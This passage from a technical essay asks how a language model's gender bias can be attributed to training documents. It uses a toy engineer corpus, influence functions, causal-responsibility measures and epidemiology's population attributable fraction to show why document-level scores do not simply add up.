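| 200 and 800 | −0.30 | +0.0008 | −0.0008 |

Every sentence in the balanced corpus helps to keep it balanced, because removing any one would upset the balance. Similarly, the astronomer's obituary that added most to the bias of the New York Times corpus would presumably have reduced the imbalance in an archive that mostly profiled female astronomers.

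*Data Shapley* (2019) proposes a way to value individual training examples, but acknowledges that an example's value depends on the others in the training set and can change greatly in a different context. Defenders of the corpus view can argue that such a value isn't really a property of the document.

### Missing text

A skew can also come from missing text. Adding 600 "she" sentences to the engineer corpus would give 800 of each kind and reduce the bias to zero. If their absence causes the bias, it can't be attributed to any of the 1,000 existing sentences.

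Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use this idea to model how datasets become biased. They are interested in labelled datasets for language understanding, such as film reviews in which the word "amazing" nearly always comes with a positive label. In their model, somebody draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever a particular feature appears with a label that the collector is biased against, the collector rejects the example with probability r and draws another. Among the examples that have the feature, the share with the favoured label is then:

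share = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

With no rejection the share is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as r approaches 1. A share of 0.8, as in the engineer corpus, requires an r of 0.75. Someone who started with 800 sentences of each kind and threw away three-quarters of the "she" sentences would end up with the engineer corpus. Collecting more text in the same way would not lower the expected share, which is 0.8 at any corpus size. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model is a reasonable first approximation of the result, not that people build datasets this way.

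Probably the best argument for the corpus view is that bias can come from missing documents. The engineer corpus could contain everything ever written about engineers, or it could be what remains of a balanced collection after somebody discarded 600 sentences. The bias has a different explanation in each case, but the documents and their leave-one-out effects are identical, so no score for the existing documents can distinguish between the two. Real corpora have similar gaps, and Rauh and colleagues recommend considering which data may be missing because of factors such as regional differences in internet access.

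### Interchangeable documents

Deleting any 600 of the 800 "he" sentences brings the engineer corpus to parity. The number of ways to choose those 600 has 194 digits. Each "he" sentence belongs to exactly three-quarters of the possible sets, so there is no reason to attribute the bias to one sentence rather than another.

The argument works only if the documents are alike, and in real text they often aren't. In the New York Times corpus, 1,000 selected articles had far more effect than 10,000 random ones. Even when documents are alike, each might have an equal share in the bias rather than none.

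Gardner and colleagues call it "somewhat unsatisfying" to remove whole examples because of bias in one feature, since a document contains much more than that feature. However, they found that a subset of examples chosen by an existing filtering method had far fewer skewed associations than a random subset of the same size.

### A statistic as the cause

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, treat properties of the corpus as causes of a model's predictions. They studied how models complete prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". A model might ignore the word "born" and choose the place that appears most often with Obama in the training text, which is Chicago. They decided against influence functions because these concern single examples, whose influence is hard to interpret, and don't explain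 the model's behavior in general.

The most direct test would be to change how often words occur together in the training text and retrain the model, but this was impractical. The researchers instead graphed their assumptions about how facts, phrasing, training text and predictions affect one another, and used the graph to determine which factors to hold constant when comparing existing cases. For each subject, such as Obama, they compared the object that most often shares a sentence with it to the next most common one, using the same prompt and adjusting for how often each pair occurred together.

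Other prompts change the meaning but call for the same type of answer, such as "X acquired Y" in place of "X worked for Y". A model that relies only on how often X and Y occur together will answer both the same way.

For BERT-base, an early language model, appearing with the subject more often than any other object raised an object's chance of being the answer by 18.54 percentage points. The presence of the exact sentence in the training text had an effect of only 2.95 points, and this is the closest the study comes to measuring the influence of a particular piece of text. The averages for 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting points and data order were similar, at 17.83 and 3.73 points. Untrained models with random weights showed almost no effect of how often the subject and object appeared together.

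The result varied by model and by the kind of fact. In a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves, the count of subjects with objects had an effect of only 5.83 points, about the same as the exact sentence, while the count of objects with particular phrasings had an effect of 16.62. Across the 25 BERT models, the average effect of the object that appears most often with the subject ranged from 57.73 for the manufacturers of products to 0.01 for people's occupations. The occupation prompts concern named individuals rather than women or men in general, but the 0.01 figure is still a reason to be cautious about applying the overall result to stereotypes about engineers.

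The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the answers, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. *Pythia* (2023), which introduces a suite of language models for research, studies gender bias more directly by repeating parts of pretraining with altered corpus statistics. Comparing two different corpora instead would change many other things at once.

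### The reply that every statistic comes from documents

These findings are compatible with tracing bias to documents, since every corpus statistic is a summary of documents. For example, removing a document changes a co-occurrence count by a definite amount, and that change affects the bias.

Brunet and colleagues make this connection explicit with what they call the bias gradient, a table of how much the bias would change with a small increase in each co-occurrence count. Multiplying each entry by the amount that a document adds to the count, and summing the results, gives an estimate of the document's leave-one-out effect:

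leave-one-out effect of k ≈ sum over word pairs of (change in bias per unit of the count) × (amount k adds to the count)

The same calculation works for the engineer corpus, where the bias is h/(h + s) − 0.5 for h "he" sentences and s "she" sentences. Each additional "he" sentence raises the bias by about s/(h + s)², and each additional "she" sentence lowers it by about h/(h + s)². With 800 "he" sentences and 200 "she" sentences, these effects are 0.0002 and 0.0008, the same as the effects of removing a sentence. A document's effect on the bias is the effect of the statistic multiplied by what the document adds to that statistic.

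This is a good reply to much of the case for the corpus. An innocent sentence can have an effect, and each of 800 identical sentences can have the same effect. The gradient applies to additions as well as removals, so a researcher can also estimate how much another "she" sentence would reduce the bias before anybody writes it. The estimate doesn't explain why that sentence was missing.

Dependence on the rest of the corpus is not a serious problem on this view either, because each document has a well-defined average effect once the corpus, the training procedure and the measure of bias are fixed. Averaging over many possible datasets from the same source gives a number that depends less on one particular corpus, and *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) defines a data point's value this way.

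The reply works best for small changes to the corpus. Brunet and colleagues allow the unit of analysis to be a paragraph, a document or a set of documents, as long as it is a relatively small part of the corpus. But bringing the engineer corpus to parity requires removing 600 sentences, or 60% of it.

### Whether a marginal effect is a share

The two sides can agree on every number in the engineer corpus. They disagree about whether the 0.0002 that a "he" sentence adds should be called that sentence's share of the bias. The word "share" suggests that part of the 0.30 belongs to that sentence, regardless of what else is in the corpus.

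Some causes do have shares in this sense. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of gravity and electricity both accelerating a particle. In classical physics, it makes sense to ask which contributes more, because each force can be calculated independently from its own law, and the total force is the sum of the two.

Nobody can calculate how much one sentence about an engineer adds to the bias without knowing about the other 999 sentences. The philosophy paper *Causal contribution and causal exclusion* describes the general tension. What an event causes depends on its circumstances, yet we often want to say that the event has an influence of its own.

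A "he" sentence does have something like an influence of its own, because it raises the model's share of "he" in all three corpora in the table. But the size of the effect differs by a factor of four between them, and whether it makes the model more or less biased depends entirely on the other sentences. The figure 0.0002 is therefore more accurately described as the sentence's marginal effect in this corpus, and calling it a fixed share would be misleading. A developer also needs to know this marginal effect to predict the result of removing the sentence.

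*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tests whether influence functions find the training examples relevant to a fact or a grammatical construction. The test requires a property that specific examples carry, rather than one that emerges from interactions across examples. The ratio of pronouns in the engineer corpus isn't carried by specific examples, so a method could do well on this test and still be unreliable for stereotypes that come from proportions.

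### Causal contribution and blame

The corpus view appeals partly because it seems wrong to blame a harmless sentence. But a sentence can contribute to a bias without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the two separately.

Chockler and Halpern begin with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. The candidate would still have won if any one voter had switched sides, so a simple counterfactual test implies that no voter caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead count how many other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If this number is N, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). Here five other votes would have to change, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

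By the same rule, if the only change allowed is removing "he" sentences, each one has a responsibility of 1/600 for the model's preference for "he". After 599 others are removed, 201 "he" sentences remain against 200 "she" sentences, and removing one more ends the preference. If a developer can change "he" to "she" instead, only 299 other sentences have to change first, and the responsibility is 1/300. An innocuous, interchangeable sentence can therefore bear some causal responsibility, but the amount depends on which changes one considers.

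Blame, on Chockler and Halpern's definition, also depends on what somebody knew, or perhaps should have known, before acting. A doctor who had no idea that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure may be fully responsible for a patient's death from it but not to blame. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that moral judgements require considering intentions and alternatives, which their definitions leave out.

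Blame in this sense requires knowledge, so it might fall on a document's author, whoever collected the corpus or the developer who trained a model on it, but not on the document itself. Someone who wrote about an engineer checking a bridge could hardly have foreseen the effect on a language model, whereas a developer can count the pronouns in the corpus before training and act on the result.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame", but an accurate score could do the same if people treat it as a measure of fault. The New York Times did nothing wrong by publishing an astronomer's obituary, however much the article added to the bias. But a collector who knowingly threw away three-quarters of the "she" sentences could well be to blame for the model's bias, even though nothing in the remaining documents would reveal the removal.

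## The case for attributing bias to classes of documents: the population attributable fraction

One "he" sentence adds 0.0002 to a bias of 0.30, and it would have a different effect in another corpus. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with smoking and lung cancer. They usually can't tell which smokers with the disease would have developed it anyway, and the effect of smoking depends on what else people have been exposed to. But they can estimate how many fewer cases there would have been if nobody had smoked. Similarly, attributing bias to a class of documents means asking how much of the bias would be absent if the corpus did not contain that class.

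### Cases that would not have occurred

The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases of a disease that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, write it as:

attributable fraction = (O − E) ÷ O

The population attributable fraction is (O − E)/O, where O is the observed number of cases and E is the number expected if nobody had been exposed. In the early 1950s, the epidemiologist Richard Doll estimated that 1,875 of the 11,189 lung cancer deaths in England and Wales would have occurred without smoking, which gives an attributable fraction of 83%.

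Nobody can observe E, because the smokers did smoke. Epidemiologists instead estimate it from people who were not exposed. Let p be the proportion of the population that is exposed, and let RR be the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. A formula that Levin published in 1953 then gives:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

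If 40% of people are exposed and the relative risk is 3, the fraction is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and the risk is 5% without the exposure and 15% with it. The 600 unexposed people have 30 cases and the 400 exposed people have 60, for a total of 90. Without the exposure there would have been 50 cases, so 40 of the 90 are attributable to it. The other 20 cases among exposed people would have happened anyway.

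Levin's formula uses the unexposed group's risk to estimate what the exposed group's risk would have been without the exposure. Suzuki and Yamamoto (2023), in *Attributable fraction and related measures*, prove that the formula is correct only if these two risks are equal. They give a hypothetical example in which 14.4% of overweight people die, compared with 18% of people of normal weight. Levin's formula gives an attributable fraction of −11%, as if being overweight prevented deaths. But the people of normal weight are much more likely to smoke. Among smokers and non-smokers alike, being overweight raises the risk of death by a fifth, and the true attributable fraction is 7.4%.

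### Sufficient causes and their components

Not all smokers get lung cancer, and some people who never smoked do. Kenneth Rothman's model of sufficient causes, introduced in 1976, accounts for both facts. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions, called component causes, that inevitably produces the disease. In their example, a person breaks a hip on an icy path. The component causes might include the ice, the shoes, the lack of a handrail and a head injury years earlier that damaged the person's balance. Changing any one of them would have prevented this fracture, although a different set of conditions could still cause another fracture.

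On this model, the strength of a cause depends on the prevalence of the other causes it acts with. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one of them and conclude that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will conclude that diet causes the trait. Both the genes and the corn are necessary, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation to either.

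Defenders of the corpus view object that a document's effect depends on the other documents, but epidemiologists accept the same dependence in their own measures. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, warn against treating an attributable fraction as a biological constant, because it describes one population under particular conditions. A fraction for a class of documents would likewise describe one corpus, one training procedure and one measure of bias.

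### Excess cases and etiologic cases

"Attributable to the exposure" can mean two things. Greenland and Robins call a case an excess case if it would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. They call it an etiologic case if the exposure helped cause it, even if the person would have fallen ill later anyway. Suppose machine-gun fire kills a soldier ten seconds before an artillery shell that would have killed him lands in his trench. He is an etiologic case because the gunfire caused his death, but he is not an excess case in a count of that day's deaths because he would have died that day anyway.

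The excess fraction and the etiologic fraction can differ greatly, and the data may not show by how much. Greenland and Robins imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with the 18 who would have developed it without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. If the radiation made every case occur five years early, it contributed to all 24 and the etiologic fraction is 100%. If it instead caused mutations in six people and did not affect the rest, the etiologic fraction is also 25%. The number of cases is the same in both scenarios, so only biological knowledge could distinguish them. VanderWeele (2010), in *Attributable Fractions for Sufficient Cause Interactions*, could derive only lower bounds for etiologic fractions.

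Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain that comparing groups can undercount the cases a factor helped cause, because some people acquire more than one sufficient cause. In their hypothetical study of liver cancer, 5 of 100 people with a certain gene deletion develop the disease, compared with 3 of 100 otherwise identical people without it. The deletion helped cause three of the five cases, but one of those three people later acquired another sufficient cause and would have become ill without the deletion. The comparison therefore finds only two excess cases. With enough redundancy, a real cause can appear to have no effect.

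### Why the fractions need not sum to 100%

When several causes each have an attributable fraction, the fractions can't be treated as separate shares of the total. Pearce and Greenland (2023) illustrate this in *On causal and preventive interdependence* with an example about asbestos, smoking and lung cancer. In a group of 1,000 people with neither exposure there would be 1 case. With asbestos alone there would be 5, with smoking alone 10, and with both 35. The separate effects add 4 and 9 cases to the background case, which makes 14. If neither exposure ever prevents the disease or substitutes for the other in causing it, the remaining 21 cases required both exposures.

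| What caused the cases | Cases | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background factors only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asbestos without smoking | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Smoking without asbestos | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Asbestos and smoking together | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 25 |

Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71%. (Pearce and Greenland's manuscript gives 61% for asbestos, which is an error.) The two fractions sum to 157% because each includes the 21 joint cases. Removing both exposures would prevent 34 cases, or 97%.

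Ignoring this overlap has led to bad arguments. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in the 1970s over a claim by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that this left much less than 40% for work. But a cancer that needed both smoking and a workplace chemical counts towards both, so the percentage for work can't be found by subtracting the others from 100%.

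In *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, Krieger (2017) finds the same mistake in much more recent work. The County Health Rankings, an influential American project, attribute health 40% to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. Krieger also discusses a table of the causes of cancer that Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. Their best estimates summed to 97%, although they knew that such figures should not be added. When Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more".

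Krieger argues that people force the fractions for different causes to sum to 100% because they still think of nature and nurture as separate and competing, when most outcomes need both. This is a good argument against dividing an outcome among causes that interact. But Krieger's claim that the fractions must sum to more than 100% is too strong. If two causes are redundant, removing either one may prevent few cases or none, so the fractions can sum to well below 100%.

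### From patients to documents

The definition is easy to adapt to text. For a class of documents S:

attributable fraction of S = (bias with the full corpus − bias without S) ÷ (bias with the full corpus)

The numerator is the group effect of S, with nothing put in the place of the removed documents.

Levin's formula requires a relative risk, which cannot be calculated for the documents in a training corpus. In a study of lung cancer, each person either has the disease or doesn't, and the unexposed people provide an estimate of what would have happened to the others without the exposure. But a developer trains one model on all the documents in a corpus, and the bias is in that model. A "he" sentence has no bias of its own to compare with that of a "she" sentence. Therefore, only the counterfactual definition still applies.

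Etiologic fractions don't apply well to a corpus either, so the useful measure is the excess fraction. An etiologic fraction requires separate cases, because it counts the cases that the exposure contributed to. Every "he" the model writes could be treated as a case, but all 1,000 sentences together determine the model's probability of writing "he". Any class that affected that probability even slightly would have contributed to every case, and its etiologic fraction would be 100%.

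A developer can train one model with S and another without it, and measure the bias of each. Epidemiologists can't make the equivalent comparison, because they see what happens to a person either with the exposure or without it, never both. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The developer's comparison still needs several training runs with S and several without it because of training noise, which is expensive for a large model, but it doesn't require the assumption that one group of people can stand in for another.

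### Two classes of engineer sentences

Suppose that 300 of the "he" sentences in the engineer corpus come from obituaries and another 300 from company newsletters. Removing the obituaries leaves 500 "he" sentences out of 700, a share of 0.714. The bias falls from 0.300 to 0.214, so the attributable fraction of the obituaries is 0.086 ÷ 0.300, or 29%. Removing only the newsletters also gives a fraction of 29%. Removing both classes leaves 200 sentences of each kind and no bias, so their combined attributable fraction is 100%.

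The separate fractions sum to only 57% because the effect of a removal depends on how many "he" sentences are left. Removing the first 300 lowers the share by 0.086 and removing the next 300 lowers it by 0.214, so whichever class is removed second appears to account for 71% of the bias. Epidemiologists call these sequential fractions. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a way to average them over every order of removal, which here would give each class 50%.

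The shortfall grows as the classes get smaller. If each of the 600 sentences is its own class, each has an attributable fraction of about 0.07%, and the 600 fractions sum to 40%. Removing all 600 sentences would eliminate the bias, so adding up the leave-one-out effects of a group of documents can understate how much bias the group causes.

### Fractions that sum to 200%, and to zero

Fractions can also sum to much more than 100% when a stereotype depends on two kinds of text. In a different, hypothetical corpus, no sentence mentions an engineer and a pronoun together. One class of documents links engineers to technical talk ("The engineer asked about the voltage"), and another links technical talk to men ("He explained the voltage to the others"). A model that connects words through the contexts they share could learn from these two classes to associate engineers with men.

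Suppose that this is the only route to the association, and that the model uses "he" and "she" equally when it has no information. The bias then disappears if the developer removes either the documents about engineers and voltage, which connect engineers with technical talk, or the documents about men and voltage, which connect technical talk with men. Like the genes and the yellow corn, each class has an attributable fraction of 100%. The fractions sum to 200%, although removing both classes can't eliminate more than the whole bias.

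Something similar seems to happen in real text, because some New York Times articles affected the science and arts bias through synonyms of the test's words. In such cases, a developer who found that one class had a fraction of 100% would be wrong to conclude that no other documents mattered.

The opposite can happen when sources resemble each other. Suppose a developer trains a model on two newspapers, each with 800 "he" sentences and 200 "she" sentences about engineers. Removing either newspaper leaves the share of "he" at 0.8, so each has an attributable fraction of zero. Removing both leaves no text about engineers, and on the same assumption as before, the bias disappears. The fractions sum to zero although the newspapers together account for all of the bias. Treating either zero as proof that the newspaper did not contribute to the stereotype would be the mistake that Gatto and Campbell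 warn about.

### A question about an intervention

The best argument for the population attributable fraction is that developers can act on it, because it measures how much the bias would fall if they removed a given class of documents. The documents need not be offensive, and their share of the bias can vary with the rest of the corpus. The measure therefore applies to the "he" sentences, even though they are inoffensive and their effect depends on the "she" sentences. The effect of a large class is also easier to distinguish from training noise than the effect of one document.

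Levine (2007) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that the fraction of a disease that could be eliminated has no meaning unless someone can name an intervention that would eliminate it. For example, persuading obese people to change their diet and exercise habits would affect mortality differently than removing the same weight by liposuction, and neither effect would necessarily match the published fraction of deaths attributed to obesity. Developers of language models can name such an intervention more easily than public health officials can, because they can delete exactly the documents they specify and leave the rest unchanged.

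An attributable fraction is incomplete without a stated intervention on the documents, even when the class and the corpus are clear. Deleting 300 "he" sentences from the engineer corpus removes 29% of the bias, while changing "he" to "she" in the same sentences removes all of it.

The approach also applies to missing text. Greenland and Robins point out that saying a factor's presence prevents a disease is logically equivalent to saying its absence causes the disease. If adding 600 "she" sentences would bring the engineer corpus to parity, then the absence of those sentences has an attributable fraction of 100%. So does the presence of 600 of the "he" sentences. Both fractions are correct because they measure the effects of different changes, and a developer can choose between the changes based on whether it is easier to find new text or give up existing text.

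Mansournia and Altman note that the attributable fraction assumes a perfect intervention, and that many people would keep smoking whatever the law. For changes that only reduce an exposure, they recommend a related measure, the generalised impact fraction. The same measure can be applied to document filters, which will also miss some of their targets. If a filter finds only half of the 600 sentences that a developer wants to remove from the engineer corpus, it removes 29% of the bias rather than 50%.

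Krieger recommends estimating the effect of one change at a time, without trying to divide the total among causes. One study she cites estimated that a minimum wage of $15 an hour would have reduced premature deaths in New York City by 4% to 8%. That estimate is useful even if we don't know what fraction of deaths is due to smoking or poor housing. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to drop a collection of obituaries can estimate how that would affect the model's stereotyping without knowing what fraction of it is due to other classes of documents.

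The measure is less helpful for dividing up responsibility. Greenland and Robins consider a lung cancer patient who was exposed to both asbestos and smoking and seeks compensation for both. If each responsible party paid its attributable fraction of the loss, the patient could receive more than the entire loss. A rule for splitting the cases that needed both causes would avoid this, but Greenland and Robins regard choosing that rule as a legal decision rather than a scientific one. Similarly, if one company had supplied the documents about engineers and voltage and another had supplied those about men and voltage, retraining would show that the stereotype needed both sets, but not how much each company should pay.

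### Who chooses the classes

An attributable fraction depends on how the class is defined. Levine mentions that one could report a fraction of 100% for breast cancer by defining the exposure as being older than 15. Broad classes of text give equally uninformative results. Removing every document that mentions engineers would eliminate any bias the model learned about them, but it would not show which of those documents mattered. The fraction for a narrow class, by contrast, may be small only because other documents produce the same bias.

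An attributable fraction is less informative when the class is chosen after seeing the results. The 10,000 articles that Brunet and colleagues chose for their large estimated effects have an attributable fraction of 92% for the bias in word2vec. But that class was defined only by the articles' estimated effect on the bias, so presenting the 92% as a discovery about a kind of journalism would be misleading. A fraction for obituaries of scientists would be more informative, even if much smaller, because someone could define that class without looking at the bias and test the result in another newspaper.

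Two developers who agree on the class, the intervention and the measure of bias should get the same fraction, apart from training noise. They may still disagree about which classes are worth testing, and retraining can't settle that.

### The baseline and the risk of overshooting

Epidemiologists also have to choose a baseline, usually for the exposure. *Diseases due to unhealthy environments*, an estimate of the global burden of disease, compares actual exposures with achievable levels, some of which other populations have already reached. Everyone agrees that fewer cases of a disease would be better, but people can also disagree about which outcome counts as zero stereotyping.

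Suppose 70% of engineers are men, and a developer uses this figure as the neutral point instead of 50%. The bias of the engineer corpus is then 0.10. Removing the 300 obituaries still lowers the share of "he" from 0.800 to 0.714, but this now removes 86% of the bias instead of 29%. If 80% of engineers are men and the developer uses that figure, the bias is zero and the fraction is undefined. Pearce and Greenland observe that there is often no correct reference group for an exposure like gender, and there often seems to be no correct share of "he" either.

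Removing too much is another danger. An attributable fraction for a disease can't exceed 100%, because there can't be fewer than zero cases. A bias score can go below zero, and the fraction then rises above 100%:

| "He" sentences removed | Share of "he" | Bias relative to parity | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.714 | +0.214 | 29% |
| 400 | 0.667 | +0.167 | 44% |
| 600 | 0.500 | 0 | 100% |
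| 700 | 0.333 | −0.167 | 156% |
| 800 | 0 | −0.500 | 267% |

The natural class to define in this corpus is sentences that call an engineer "he". Removing all of them produces a model that never calls an engineer "he" and is further from parity than the original. Brunet and colleagues reversed the bias of the New York Times corpus in the same way.

Measuring bias as the unsigned distance from parity would keep the fraction from exceeding 100%. But removing 400 sentences and removing 700 would then both score 44%, although the first model still favours "he" and the second favours "she". Keeping the sign and reporting the remaining bias as well as the fraction is safer.

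## Whether the contributions of documents add up

A developer who has scored every document will probably want to add up the scores to find, for instance, how much of a model's bias came from one newspaper. In the engineer corpus, however, leave-one-out effects don't add up to the bias. Each "he" sentence scores 0.2/999, or about +0.0002, and each "she" sentence scores −0.8/999, or about −0.0008. The 800 "he" sentences therefore total about +0.16 and the 200 "she" sentences about −0.16. The sum is exactly zero, although the bias is 0.30.

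The sum of the scores for part of the corpus can also differ from the effect of removing that part. The scores of 600 "he" sentences sum to 0.12, but removing them eliminates the whole bias of 0.30. The gap is much smaller for small groups. Removing k of the "he" sentences lowers the bias by 0.2k/(1,000 − k), while their scores sum to about 0.0002k. The two figures agree to within about 1% for ten sentences, and for 100 sentences they are 0.022 and 0.020.

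### Why the scores sum to zero

Ideally, training ends at the parameters where the average loss is lowest. The slope of the average loss is zero there, so the gradients of all the documents cancel out:

(1/N) × (sum of ∇L(z, θ) over all documents z) = 0

In the engineer corpus, 800 gradients of −1.25 cancel 200 gradients of 5. The influence formula multiplies every document's gradient by the same query gradient and the same inverse Hessian, so the scores must cancel as well:

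sum of all scores = −∇B(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (average of all the document gradients) = 0

This holds for a model of any size and any smooth measure of bias. An influence score measures how the model changes when a document gets a little more weight. Giving every document 1% more weight multiplies the whole loss by 1.01, so the same parameters still minimize it. Likewise, a model trained on two copies of the engineer corpus would still write "he" 80% of the time.

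A score is therefore relative to the rest of the corpus. A "he" sentence has a positive score because it shifts the model towards "he" more than the average document does. If all 1,000 sentences used "he", the bias would be 0.50, the largest possible, but removing any one sentence would not change it, so every leave-one-out effect would be zero.

The total can differ from zero if the developer uses regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small or close to some default. Suppose the penalty has the same effect as adding 100 permanent sentences of each kind. The model then writes "he" 75% of the time, for a bias of 0.25, and the 1,000 leave-one-out effects sum to 0.04. The total can also differ from zero if training stops early. The influence scores then sum to the predicted change in bias if training took one more step towards the minimum. Neither total has to equal the bias.

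### Whether the GloVe scores decompose the bias

Brunet and colleagues treat differential bias as a decomposition of the total bias and suggest using it to study how bias varies with information such as a document's author. The argument above doesn't quite apply to GloVe, because GloVe's loss is a sum over words and the gradients that cancel belong to words, not documents. The algorithm also holds GloVe's offsets fixed when it estimates the effect of removing a document. The articles' scores therefore don't have to sum to zero.

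One can still work out roughly what the contributions should sum to. A document's effect is approximately the bias gradient multiplied by the counts that the document adds. Summed over all documents, this gives the change in bias when every count grows by the same proportion. If every count doubled, the logarithms that GloVe fits would all rise by the same amount. The offsets could absorb that rise, so the word vectors would change only because of the ceiling on the weight of common word pairs. True leave-one-out effects in GloVe should therefore sum to fairly close to zero, at least if training reaches the best fit. The estimated scores may have a different total because the algorithm that estimates them holds the offsets fixed.

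The total does not have to equal the d of 1.14 in the New York Times corpus in either case. The article with the largest effect changed d by an estimated 0.38%, which is the size of its effect relative to d, not the portion of d it accounts for. It is reasonable to compare the scores of two articles, but not to add up the scores of every sports article and call the result the sports section's share of the bias.

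### Redundant and complementary documents

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that additivity is a consequence of the first-order approximation and not a property of retraining. The usual formula follows the measured quantity in a straight line from its present value, and effects along a straight line always add up. They keep the next term, which accounts for the curvature of the measure. For a group S, with the sign set so that a positive effect means the group adds bias, their estimate is:

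group effect of S ≈ (sum of the individual scores) − (1/2N²) × (sum of κ(a, b) over all pairs in S)

κ(a, b) = u(a)ᵀ × H_B × u(b)

Here u(a) is H⁻¹ × ∇L(a, θ), which is proportional to the shift in the parameters when document a is removed. H_B is the Hessian of the measure, not of the training loss. The sum counts each pair of documents in both orders and pairs each document with itself.

In most of their work, they measure the loss on test examples, which usually curves upwards. κ is then positive when two training examples push the parameters in similar directions. Such examples are redundant, so adding both helps less than the sum of their scores suggests, and removing both does more harm than the sum suggests. When κ is negative, the examples are complementary, and adding both helps more than the sum suggests.

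Heo and colleagues proved a simple rule for logistic regression, a model that assigns each example a probability of having label 1 rather than label 0:

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a) × (σ_b − y_b) × (similarity of a and b)

y is the example's actual label and σ is the probability the model gives to label 1. The difference σ − y is negative for examples with label 1 and positive for examples with label 0. Similar examples are therefore redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels. The researchers extended the result to deep networks that choose among many classes. A language model also chooses among many classes when it predicts the next word, so the same reasoning should apply to it. Two sentences that continue "The engineer said" with "he" largely repeat each other, while a "he" sentence and a "she" sentence together tell the model that both continuations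 occur.

Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model. Four classify images and two predict numbers, and the models range from logistic regression to a small image network called ResNet-9. For each combination, they formed 50 groups of training examples, each made up of a random example and its nearest neighbours, measured by the model's outputs. Most groups had 400 members. They retrained the model from scratch without each group, then compared the ranking of the actual changes in test loss with the ranking that each method predicted.

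For summed scores, the correlation between the rankings ranged from strong on handwritten digits to near zero on the harder combinations. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six cases, improving it by up to 0.67. An earlier second-order method, which corrects the estimated shift in the parameters rather than the measure, was unstable. The groups were deliberately difficult because they contained similar examples, so the results for summed scores are closer to a worst case than to an average. But the "he" sentences in the engineer corpus are also similar to one another, so they form the same kind of difficult group.

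Redundancy also affects how a developer should use a ranking. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 example requests and answers to train the openly released language model Llama-3.1-8B. The examples with the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3 across seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 for a random selection. A method that penalised overlap with examples already chosen reached 66.9. The experiment added examples rather than removing them and didn't measure bias, but it suggests that the documents with the highest individual scores may be a poor choice as a group.

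### Where the missing effect comes from

A bias score doesn't always curve upwards as a test loss does, and when it doesn't, the interaction term can make the estimate worse. Suppose the parameter in the engineer corpus is the log-odds of "he", ln(p/(1 − p)), which is closer to how language models represent probabilities. Removing 600 "he" sentences lowers the bias by 0.30. The interaction term raises the estimate of this fall from 0.12 to 0.147, which is still only about half the true value. Removing 100 "she" sentences raises the bias by 0.089. The sum of the scores predicts a rise of 0.080, and the interaction term makes this estimate less accurate by reducing it to 0.068.

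The correction fails here because it still assumes that the shifts in the parameters add up. Each sentence makes the log-odds harder to move by the same amount. Removing 600 of the 1,000 sentences leaves only 400, so the same push moves the log-odds 2.5 times as far. Multiplying 0.12 by 2.5 gives 0.30, the correct answer.

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) address a version of this problem while keeping the scores additive. They calculate each example's score using the curvature the training loss would have without that example. In logistic regression, this only requires dividing the ordinary score by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the example alone constrains the parameters. They tested the method on image, text and audio datasets by removing 0.1% to 5% of the examples and refitting the model. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the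 effect of the removal, while the rescaled ones nearly always came close to it. The ordinary version did worst when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples and when regularisation was weak.

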